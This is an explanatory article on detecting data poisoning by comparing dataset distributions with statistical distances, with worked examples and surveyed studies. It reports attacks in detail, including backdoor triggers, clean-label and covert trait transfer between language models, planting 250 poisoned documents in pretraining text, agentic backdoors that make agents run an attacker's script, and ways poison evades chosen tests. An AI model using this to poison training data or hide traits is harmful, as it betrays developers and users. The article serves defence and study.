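# Detecting data poisoning by measuring distances between data distributions when the original dataset is unknown

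## What is data poisoning, and how could a distance between datasets reveal it?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Models learn their behaviour from examples, such as labelled photographs or pages of text, so someone who changes the examples can change the behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. It also lists a few cases outside the laboratory. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and attackers fed variants of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family.

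A defender can look for data poisoning by measuring the distance between a suspect dataset and clean data of the same kind. In principle, the defender can do this without guessing what the attacker did. But the comparison requires clean data, and nobody has any for many of the datasets people most want to check.

### The main kinds of poisoning

The crudest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels training examples, for instance by labeling photographs of cats as "dog". NIST notes that an attacker may have to poison a large percentage of the data to ruin a whole model this way.

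A backdoor is a behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In a well-known demonstration, researchers trained a traffic-sign detector to classify stop signs with a sticky note on them as speed-limit signs. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so testing its accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

Clean-label attacks alter inputs slightly and leave their labels correct. The attacker might slightly change the pixels of some frog photographs, still labelled "frog", so that the trained model later mistakes one particular aeroplane for a frog. Clean-label attacks overlap with backdoor attacks, which can also use correctly labelled examples. People are poor at spotting the altered inputs. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such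 poisons, which is close to chance.

In covert transfer, a model with some trait writes text that has no apparent connection to the trait, and a second model picks up the trait by training on that text. For example, a chatbot instructed to admire a certain company could write thousands of answers about cooking and grammar, and a model trained on those answers could come to admire the company too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used this effect to build an attack. It survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that even a defender who knows precisely how the poison entered the dataset cannot filter it out.

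### A poisoned dataset as a mixture

One equation covers all of these attacks. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat a poisoned dataset as a sample from a mixture of two distributions:

P1 = (1 − γ)P0 + γPb

Suppose a dataset contains 50,000 labeled photographs of road signs. The clean distribution, P0, gives the probability of every possible pair of photograph and label when nobody has interfered. It describes the source of the data, not these particular 50,000 photographs. The poison distribution, Pb, here consists of stop signs with a sticky note and the label "speed limit". The poisoning rate, γ, is the fraction of the training set that comes from Pb, so if the attacker replaces 500 of the photographs, γ is 0.01. The suspect dataset is a sample from P1, the resulting blend of P0 and Pb.

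In this model, each example independently comes from Pb with probability γ, so the number of poisoned photographs would vary around 500, typically by about 20. Real attackers may choose their examples more carefully than by random draw, so the equation is an idealisation. An example includes its label, so an attacker who changes only the labels still produces a Pb that differs from P0.

Subtracting P0 from both sides gives

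P1 − P0 = γ(Pb − P0)

and from this one can read off the attacker's options for hiding. A small γ shrinks the difference, and so does a Pb that closely resembles P0. Clean-label attacks and covert transfer take the latter route. In the extreme case where Pb equals P0, there is nothing to detect.

### From a distance to a test

A statistical distance measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and, for a suitable choice of distance, above zero whenever they differ. A defender who could compute the distance between P0 and P1 exactly would only have to check whether it was zero. In practice the defender has finite samples, and two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. The estimated distance is therefore a little above zero even for clean data, so the defender has to test whether it is larger than chance would produce.

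Suppose the defender has a second set of 50,000 road-sign photographs, all clean, and measures distance crudely, as the gap between the two sets in the share of photographs labelled "speed limit". If that share is 10% under P0, chance alone produces gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points between two clean sets of this size. A test that flags any gap above 0.37 points will therefore flag about 5% of clean datasets. The attacker's 500 photographs raise the expected share in the suspect dataset to 10.9%. The expected gap of 0.9 points is more than twice the threshold, and the test detects the attack over 99% of the time. If the attacker had planted only 50 photographs, the expected gap would be 0.09 points, and the test would flag the dataset about 8% of the time, only slightly above the 5% rate for clean data.

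The 5% in this example is the false positive rate, the probability that a test raises an alarm on clean data. The 99% and the 8% are values of its power, the probability that it raises an alarm when poison is present. Power depends on the amount and type of poison, and it means little without the false positive rate, since a test that always raises an alarm has perfect power. Pichler and colleagues complain that the developers of almost all backdoor defences evaluate them only on backdoored models and leave out the false positive rate. The omission matters in practice because an organisation that screens 200 clean datasets at a 5% rate can expect ten false alarms.

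Comparing only the share of "speed limit" labels would miss an attacker who alters pixels but leaves every label alone, so a useful distance must also take the photographs into account. An alarm also does not prove an attack, because the shares would differ in the same way if the clean photographs came from a country with fewer speed-limit signs. Any such difference between two data distributions, whether or not an attacker caused it, is called a distribution shift.

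A test of this type performs dataset-level detection, which means it checks whether a dataset contains poison but doesn't identify the poisoned examples. An excess of speed-limit labels, for instance, can suggest that a dataset is poisoned but not which photographs are responsible. Sample-level filtering goes further and tries to identify individual poisoned examples so that the defender can remove them. SAGE, a filtering method by Han and colleagues, starts from a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, then flags any other image that resembles the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

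A filter that reliably identified poisoned examples would also show whether the dataset was poisoned. But poisoning can be detectable in the dataset as a whole and not in individual examples, because many small deviations can add up to a measurable shift even when no single example looks odd. A distance over the whole dataset can also miss a few obvious examples that a filter would catch.

### What the defender has to compare with

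The reference is the clean data, or known distribution, that the suspect dataset is compared with. The easiest case is when the defender knows P0 itself. This can happen when the data come from a designed process, such as a simulator, and the defender can calculate how often each outcome should occur.

More often the defender has only a clean sample, say a few thousand photographs taken by trusted staff. The defender can then use a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two samples came from the same distribution. This is harder than testing against a known clean distribution P0, because the clean sample adds its own chance variation to that of the suspect dataset. It can never be easier, since someone who knows P0 can generate as many clean samples as they like.

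Or the defender may have only the suspect dataset. Pichler and colleagues formalise the other two situations, along with a defender who also knows Pb and one who receives a trained model instead of its training data. In all of their settings, the defender has some clean information.

Yet it is common to have no reference dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many web-scale image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images afresh, so the images can change after the list is made. Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, but their embeddings survived. Embeddings are the lists of numbers by which a trained network represents its inputs. By comparing embeddings, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 183 million images had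 changed by August 2022. They sampled a few thousand of the affected web domains and found none that looked malicious. A later user therefore has no untouched copy to compare with, and the innocent changes would far outnumber those made by any plausible attack.

Crowd-sourced data has a similar problem. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots. If an attacker edits a page just before the archiving software reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes as a partial remedy. Hashes let a user confirm that a file is the one the dataset's maintainer indexed, but not that the file was clean when it was indexed.

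A buyer of data sees only what the supplier delivers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often gather data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Model-generated text is perhaps the clearest example of data with no clean original. If the model that wrote it carried a hidden trait, every sample was poisoned from the start, and no earlier version exists. A defender could try to verify a clean set by hand, but that takes expert time for each example, and the annotators' failure to catch 86% of clean-label poisons suggests that checking by hand is unreliable.

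### How little poison is enough

Data poisoning can work even when the attacker changes only a tiny fraction of a dataset. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that $60 would buy enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar list. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, far more than an attacker needs. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a chosen picture. In a second experiment, where the aim was to have a chosen picture classed as not safe for work, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also looked for signs that anyone had exploited the weakness, and found none.

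Researchers studying language models used to assume that an attacker controls some percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and giving the larger models proportionally more text. According to Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues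 also found that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Planting 250 documents looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page ends up in a training corpus. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, for an overall chance of 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could do.

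The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the difficulty of the behaviour, though it can still be a tiny part of a large corpus. The figure of 250 comes from a harmless behaviour that the researchers measured straight after the first stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of making an agent that issues computer commands download and run an attacker's script, even after a full course of clean further training. Here 250 documents had no effect. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents produced the malicious command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Poisoning 0.1% of the text raised that to 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but only to 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. For fine-tuning, *SilentCall*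 (2026) reports 161 runs in which the number of poisoned examples again mattered and their share of the data did not. No backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) use the same mixture model and find that a language model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of γ. An attacker who wants to degrade a model overall therefore has to raise the poisoning rate, which also makes the distance between datasets easier to measure. A backdoor may need only a fixed number of poisoned examples, in which case a larger dataset makes the attack harder to detect. If the 500 poisoned road signs were among 5 million photographs instead of 50,000, and the clean set grew by the same factor, the expected gap in "speed limit" labels would shrink a hundredfold,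 to 0.009 percentage points, while the chance variation would shrink only tenfold, to 0.019. At the same false positive rate, the test that caught the attack almost every time would now miss it more than nine times in ten.

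## Which distances are used, and what does each respond to?

The gap in the share of "speed limit" labels compares only one average. Researchers mostly use distances that compare many averages at once or compare the two distributions' probabilities directly. These distances respond quite differently to the same poison.

### Distances built from averages

Let f be any function that turns an example into a number, and write E_P f for its average when the examples come from a distribution P. For the label gap, f is 1 if the label is "speed limit" and 0 otherwise. A more demanding distance searches a whole family of functions and takes the largest gap:

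D(P, Q) = sup |E_P f − E_Q f|, over all f in the family

Here "sup" means, roughly, the largest value. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that several familiar distances have this form and differ only in the family of functions they use.

All of these distances depend on the poisoning rate in the same simple way. The suspect data come from a mixture, so the average of f under P1 is (1 − γ) times its average under P0 plus γ times its average under Pb. Subtracting this from the clean average gives

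E_P0 f − E_P1 f = γ(E_P0 f − E_Pb f)

Every gap is γ times the gap between clean data and pure poison, so the largest gap is too:

D(P0, P1) = γ D(P0, Pb)

In the road-sign example, the share of "speed limit" labels was 10% in the clean data and 100% in the poison. The gap is 90 points, and 1% of that is the 0.9 points calculated earlier. The identity is exact for every attack that fits the mixture model. Some of the distances below are usually squared, and the squared forms shrink as γ², so cutting the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.5% divides a distance by 10 and its square by 100.

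A small example shows how much the choice of family matters. Suppose each clean example is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker replaces 5% of the data with copies of one number, a. At a = 0, the poison sits in the middle of the clean data. At a = 4, only about one in 32,000 clean examples is larger than the poison. At a = 40, the poison is far beyond any plausible clean value.

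**Total variation** allows every function with values between 0 and 1. This amounts to finding the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

In the example, the event whose probability differs most between P0 and P1 is "the number is exactly a". It has probability 0 under P0 and 1 under Pb, so the total variation between P0 and P1 is 0.05 wherever the attacker puts the poison. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the functions run from −1 to 1, which doubles every total variation value.

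Total variation responds to any poison, but it is hard to estimate. Two samples of continuous measurements almost never share a value. The event "this number appears in the first sample" then has a frequency of 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the obvious estimate of the distance is 1 even when both samples are clean. A defender can sort the data into bins and take half the sum of the absolute differences in bin frequencies, but this misses differences within a bin, and the number of bins grows rapidly as features are added. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a proof that no method of estimating a distribution from samples gets close in total variation for every distribution, however large the sample.

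The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic** considers only events of the form "the number is at most t". If F_P(t) is the probability of that event under P, then

KS(P, Q) = sup |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|, over all t

To estimate the KS distance, the defender computes the share of each sample that lies at or below t and finds the t where the two shares differ most. With the poison at a = 4, almost all the clean data and none of the poison lie just below 4, so the distance is 0.05. With the poison at a = 0, only half the clean data lie below it, and the distance is 0.025. The KS statistic depends only on the order of the numbers, so moving the poison from 4 to 40 makes almost no difference. The statistic is suited to testing one feature at a time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) note in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that classical tests of this type are efficient only for one-dimensional data.

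The **Wasserstein-1 distance** allows functions of any size, as long as their slope is never steeper than 1. It also has a physical reading. If P is a pile of sand and Q is another pile of the same weight, it is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For single numbers,

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

For two one-dimensional samples of equal size, the defender can estimate Wasserstein-1 (W1) by sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the gaps. In higher dimensions, the defender has to solve a linear program to find the best pairing. In the example, 5% of the probability moves an average distance of 4, so W1 is 0.20. It is 2.0 at a = 40 and 0.040 at a = 0. This makes Wasserstein-1 the natural choice when poison is rare but extreme. However, its estimate converges slowly when the data has many features. Sriperumbudur and colleagues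 prove a rate of n^(−1/d) for its sampling error, given n examples with d features and d above 2. At that rate, halving the error with ten features takes about a thousand times as much data.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a family of smooth functions defined by a kernel, which is a score k(x, y) for the similarity of two examples. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a two-sample test on it. Its square has a convenient formula:

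MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where X and X′ are independent examples from P, and Y and Y′ are independent examples from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity across them. The standard unbiased estimate, given for instance in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of examples and never pairs an example with itself. It can come out slightly negative.

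With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the similarity of two numbers is 1 if they are identical, 0.61 if they are 1 apart and almost 0 if they are 4 apart. Two clean examples have an average similarity of 0.577, and two copies of the poison have a similarity of 1. At a = 4, twice the average similarity between clean data and poison is 0.026. The squared MMD between P0 and Pb is therefore 0.577 + 1 − 0.026 = 1.551. Its square root is 1.246, and 5% of that is 0.062. This last value barely rises at a = 40, to 0.063, because the similarity between clean data and poison was already almost 0 at a = 4. At a = 0 it drops to 0.020.

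The kernel determines which differences MMD detects. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD is the difference in means, which is zero when the poison is at 0. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that this failure cannot happen with a "characteristic" kernel, for which MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The bell-shaped kernel above is characteristic, but its width still affects MMD. With a kernel ten times wider, the MMD at a = 4 falls from 0.062 to 0.019, while moving the poison to 40 raises it to 0.071.

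*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule that sets the kernel's width to the median distance between examples. In the worked example that would be about 0.95, close to the 1 used here. With many features, a poorly chosen width can make MMD tiny even when the distributions differ greatly. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a formula for two normal distributions with variance 2 and means 1 apart in every coordinate. With the width fixed at 1, the MMD is 0.29 in one dimension and 0.0004 in twenty. Yet the distributions become much easier to tell apart, with total variation rising from 0.28 to 0.89. MMD shrinks because nearly all pairs of examples in twenty dimensions are far apart relative to the width, so the kernel gives them all a similarity close to zero.

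**Energy distance** replaces the kernel with ordinary distances between examples:

E(P, Q) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The defender estimates the energy distance with averages over pairs, as for MMD. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) that it is a squared MMD, up to a constant factor, for a kernel built from distances. It therefore shrinks as γ². It needs no kernel width, and unlike MMD with the bell-shaped kernel, it keeps growing as the poison moves away, from 0.017 at a = 4 to 0.20 at a = 40. It requires the average size of an example to be finite, which can fail for very heavy-tailed data.

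### Distances built from probability ratios

The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** asks how much more probable a typical example from P is under P than under Q. If p and q are the probabilities (or densities), then

KL(P‖Q) = E_P ln(p(X)/q(X))

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the example, P1 spreads only 95% of its probability over the values that clean data take. The probability density at each of those values is therefore 1/0.95 times as high under P0 as under P1, and KL(P0‖P1) = ln(1/0.95) = 0.051. In the other direction, P1 gives a probability of 5% to the value a, while P0 gives a probability of zero to any exact value. The ratio of P1's probability to P0's at a is infinite, and so is KL(P1‖P0).

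An infinite distance doesn't measure the amount of poison, since one part in a billion would give the same result. A harmless value missing from the clean distribution would also make the distance infinite. If the attacker scattered the poison around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, instead of repeating one number, KL(P1‖P0) would be about 0.29.

The **Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence** avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

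JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. In the example it is 0.018 for every a.

The γ identity does not apply to KL or JS divergence. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that belongs to both the family built from averages and the family built from ratios. When the poison takes values that clean data never take, KL(P0‖P1) and JS shrink roughly in proportion to γ. When the poison overlaps with the clean data, they typically shrink in proportion to γ², which makes small amounts of poison much harder to detect.

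To estimate these divergences, a defender must estimate a ratio of probabilities, either by counting examples in bins or by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the odds from an ideal classifier equal this ratio multiplied by a known constant that accounts for unequal sample sizes. The defender can then average the logarithm of the ratio to estimate KL, though the quality of the classifier limits the accuracy of the estimate.

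### Means, covariances and classifiers

The **Fréchet distance between embeddings** comes from research on image generators. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which takes its embeddings from Inception, an image-recognition network. One computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the embeddings in each set and then

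FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance (a relative of Wasserstein-1 based on squared distances) between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. For single numbers it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

The Fréchet distance rises sharply as the poison moves farther from the clean data, from 0.135 at a = 4 to 64 at a = 40. But it depends only on means and covariances. If the attacker put half the poison at −1 and half at +1, the poison would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, just like the clean data, and the distance would be zero at any poisoning rate, even 100%.

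The **classifier two-sample test** measures distance with a trained classifier instead of a fixed formula. In the procedure Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe, the defender labels every clean example 0 and every suspect example 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, the classifier cannot tell the samples apart, and its accuracy on n held-out examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 examples.

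With samples of equal size, the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2. In the worked example that is 52.5%, which a classifier reaches by answering "suspect" for the value a and "clean" for everything else. A real classifier usually does worse, so its true accuracy gives a lower limit on the total variation. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that each distance built from averages also measures how well a classifier can separate the two distributions when its decision rule must come from the corresponding family of functions.

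A trained classifier can learn which features matter. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, holding out 216 for testing. The classifier test had a power of 1.00, against 0.91 for MMD with a kernel and 0.26 for a faster approximation of MMD. (The full MMD compares every pair of examples, about five billion comparisons for two sets of 50,000.) However, the two groups of papers differed throughout (γ = 1). A classifier looking for 1% poison has far fewer informative examples to learn from, and its training data can't be reused for the test. It does help the defender look for individual poisons, starting with the examples it most confidently labels "suspect".

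The exact values for the worked example, at γ = 0.05, are as follows.

| Distance between P0 and P1 | a = 0 | a = 4 | a = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| KS statistic | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| MMD, kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Energy distance | 0.0012 | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| Fréchet distance (squared, as in FID) | 0.0006 | 0.135 | 64 |
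| KL(P0‖P1) | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| KL(P1‖P0) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Best classifier accuracy | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The choice of distance should depend on how far the estimate exceeds the values that clean data would produce, not on which distance gives the largest number. A Wasserstein distance of 0.20 is not four times as detectable as a total variation of 0.05, because the two have different units and different amounts of chance variation.

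### From a distance to a p-value

The defender can find out what clean data would produce by shuffling, even for a distance whose chance variation nobody can calculate. Suppose the MMD between 1,000 clean and 1,000 suspect examples comes to some value t. The defender pools all 2,000 examples, deals them at random into two groups of 1,000, and computes the MMD again. Any difference between these groups is due to chance. After 999 such shuffles the defender counts how many gave a value of at least t. If 12 did, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. In general, with b such values in m shuffles,

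p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

In a permutation test, the p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A defender who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less has a false positive rate of at most 5%.

The added 1 counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible shuffles. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) found that many published genomics analyses had left it out. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, the shortcut b/m gives a p-value of exactly zero for about 30 genes even if no gene differs between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing can remove those false alarms. A defender who tests thousands of features separately would have the same problem. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain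 conditions, mainly that the shuffles produce distinct arrangements. Phipson and Smyth show that when the same arrangement can come up twice, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

A permutation test doesn't assume the data has any particular shape, but it does assume that, without poison, all the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Near-duplicates break this assumption. If the suspect photographs include long runs of frames from the same drive, shuffling splits up the runs and makes chance differences look smaller than they are. Some steps, such as choosing a kernel to maximise the distance, use the knowledge of which sample is which. The defender must repeat these steps after every shuffle or do them on separate data.

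### What feature-by-feature tests miss

Comparing one feature at a time is cheap and easy to interpret, and it lets a defender use the KS statistic on data with many features. But it ignores how features occur together. Suppose clean examples have two yes-or-no features, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. In the poisoned data the probabilities are:

| | Second feature: no | Second feature: yes |
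|---|---|---|
| First feature: no | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First feature: yes | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each feature is still present exactly half the time, so every distance computed on one feature alone is zero. The total variation between the joint tables is 0.1. The γ identity gives the same answer, because 20% of the new table is poison in which the two features always agree, the total variation between that poison and the clean data is 0.5, and 20% of 0.5 is 0.1.

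Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, studied an attack of this type on image generators. It changes how often two features appear together in the training data without changing how often each one appears. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each of six combinations of model, dataset and feature pair, using photographs of faces and of food. In all six, the attack significantly raised the correlation between the chosen features in the generated images. In one model, the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

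Mohus and colleagues measured stealth by comparing how often each feature appeared in images from clean and poisoned generators. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference (p-values from 0.14 to 0.91), but with only ten generators on each side, the tests could have missed small changes. The attack by definition leaves these frequencies unchanged in the training data. It was less stealthy when the features were average colours instead of yes-or-no attributes. In one of the two models, three of the six colour averages differed significantly.

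Mohus and colleagues found a significant difference between the FID scores of clean and poisoned generators in three of six cases, although they describe the scores as nearly identical. The poisoned generators scored worse in two of those cases and better in the third. These comparisons have little bearing on whether FID could reveal the poison in the training data, because each generator's images were compared with its own training set, and a generator that faithfully copies a poisoned dataset will score well.

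The change is also fairly easy to see when looking at pairs of features. In the largest attack described for one pair of facial features, the attacker changes 58% of the dataset, and the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned joint tables is also 0.58. In a separate experiment, the correlation rose significantly once the attacker controlled 10% of the data, but not at 5%.

Mohus and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a defender to know the clean joint probabilities of all feature pairs. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, and an attacker could use combinations of three or more. MMD, energy distance and classifier tests can respond to such combinations without listing them, but they need clean data for comparison, and Mohus and colleagues think guaranteed clean datasets are unrealistic too. They also argue, without testing it, that filters for unusual individual examples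 would fail because each altered example looks ordinary.

### The choice of space

Every test compares a summary of the data, so an attacker can hide changes in whatever the summary leaves out. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to rank above those in the other. One sample was a million numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the other was a million numbers that were all either −15 or 15. The p-value was 0.99, because neither sample tends to be higher. The KS statistic for the same two distributions is 0.5, which is easily detectable with so much data.

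Pichler and colleagues show that the KS statistic can fail in the same way when it is applied to a summary of the data. In their toy dataset, each example is a point in the plane with one of two labels. The detector projects the point and its label along a fixed direction to get a single number, then runs a KS test against the known clean distribution of that number. An attacker who knows the direction can choose poison that leaves this distribution unchanged. With 150 examples and a poisoning rate of 50%, the test did not detect the attack (p = 0.238), although the attack changed what a classifier learned.

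Cheng and colleagues propose keeping the summary secret. Their detector passes both samples through random polynomials that the attacker cannot predict, tests each result and combines the p-values. In simulations, the combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned samples, while clean samples were hardly affected. However, the poisoned samples contained only poison, so the simulations do not show whether the method works when only a few percent of the values are poisoned.

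For images, the simplest option is to compare raw pixels. This keeps all the information, but pixel distances are a poor measure of which changes matter. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, here scaled between 0 and 1. Turning a 3-by-3 patch from black to white, which is enough for a backdoor trigger, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 5.2. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 moves it 5.5. A distance based on raw pixels will therefore respond to ordinary changes in lighting at least as strongly as to the trigger.

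Embeddings from a trained network give more weight to the content of an image. They can make a test stronger because they leave out much of the irrelevant variation and reduce the number of dimensions. However, applying a fixed network to both samples can't add information about how they differ, so it never increases the total variation distance between them. MMD and Wasserstein distances can increase, since a network may place two images far apart that differ by only a few pixels. But if the trigger doesn't change the network's embeddings, no distance between them will reveal it. Mohus and colleagues warn that the networks behind FID were trained on everyday photographs and may miss what matters in specialised data, such as medical images.

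The defender must also decide whether to include the labels. If an attacker only relabels photographs, the distribution of photographs does not change, so every distance that leaves out the labels is exactly zero. The defender can treat each photograph and its label as a single example, for instance with a kernel that counts two examples as similar only if their labels match. The defender can also compare the samples one label at a time. In the road-sign dataset, 500 poisoned photographs make up 1% of all photographs, but about 9% of those labelled "speed limit". By the γ identity, any distance built from averages between the clean and suspect photographs with that label is then about 9% of the distance between clean speed-limit signs and the poison, which consists of stop signs. However, each comparison uses a smaller sample, and every label needs a separate test.

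## How much poison must there be before a test against clean data finds it?

Suppose the reference dataset is clean and only poison could make the suspect dataset differ from it. Whether a test finds the poison then depends on how much there is, how closely it resembles clean data, and how many examples the defender has.

### The limit for any test

A test can raise a false alarm or miss an attack. Add the false positive rate to the rate of missed attacks (one minus the power). For a dataset of N independent examples, no test can make this sum smaller than

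1 − TV(P0^N, P1^N)

P0^N is the distribution of an entire clean dataset of N examples, P1^N is the distribution of an entire poisoned one, and TV is the total variation distance. The result goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and Lucien Le Cam based a standard method for proving impossibility on it. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2024) gives a short proof. Let A be the set of datasets that a test flags as poisoned. The test's false positive rate is P0^N(A) and its miss rate is 1 − P1^N(A), so the two add up to 1 − (P1^N(A) − P0^N(A)). By definition, P1^N(A) − P0^N(A) can't exceed the total variation distance. The best test reaches this limit by flagging a dataset whenever it is more probable under P1^N than under P0^N.

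If the distance is 0, the error rates sum to 1, and the defender can do no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. If it is 0.9, the best test could have, for example, a 5% false positive rate and 95% power. That test requires knowing both the clean and poison distributions, so a real defender will usually do worse.

Pichler and colleagues derive a simpler bound from this one. The two error rates sum to at least 1 − γN·TV(P0, Pb), where γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. For the sum to be as low as 10%, the expected number must therefore be at least 0.9, or higher if the poison overlaps with the clean data. This bound requires little more than that the dataset contain some poison, and the number actually needed is often far higher.

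### Easy poison and hard poison

The easiest poison to find takes values that clean data never take, such as a negative age in a medical record. A defender who knows these values are impossible needs to see only one of them, and will never raise a false alarm. If a fraction γ of the data is poisoned, the chance that N examples include no poison is (1 − γ)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/γ. That is about 60 examples when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 3,000 when 0.1% is.

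Now suppose that each example is a single number. Clean numbers follow the standard normal distribution, and poisoned numbers follow the same bell curve moved up by 1. No single value proves anything, because clean data can produce all of them. For small γ and large N, the smallest possible sum of the error rates is approximately

2Φ(−½γ√(Nχ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (pb/p0 − 1)² over clean data, where pb and p0 are the densities of the poison and the clean data. Here it is e − 1, or 1.72. To bring the sum down to 10%, the defender needs N = 6.3/γ² examples, which is 6.3 million at γ = 0.1%. If the poison took impossible values, 2,300 examples would achieve the same sum.

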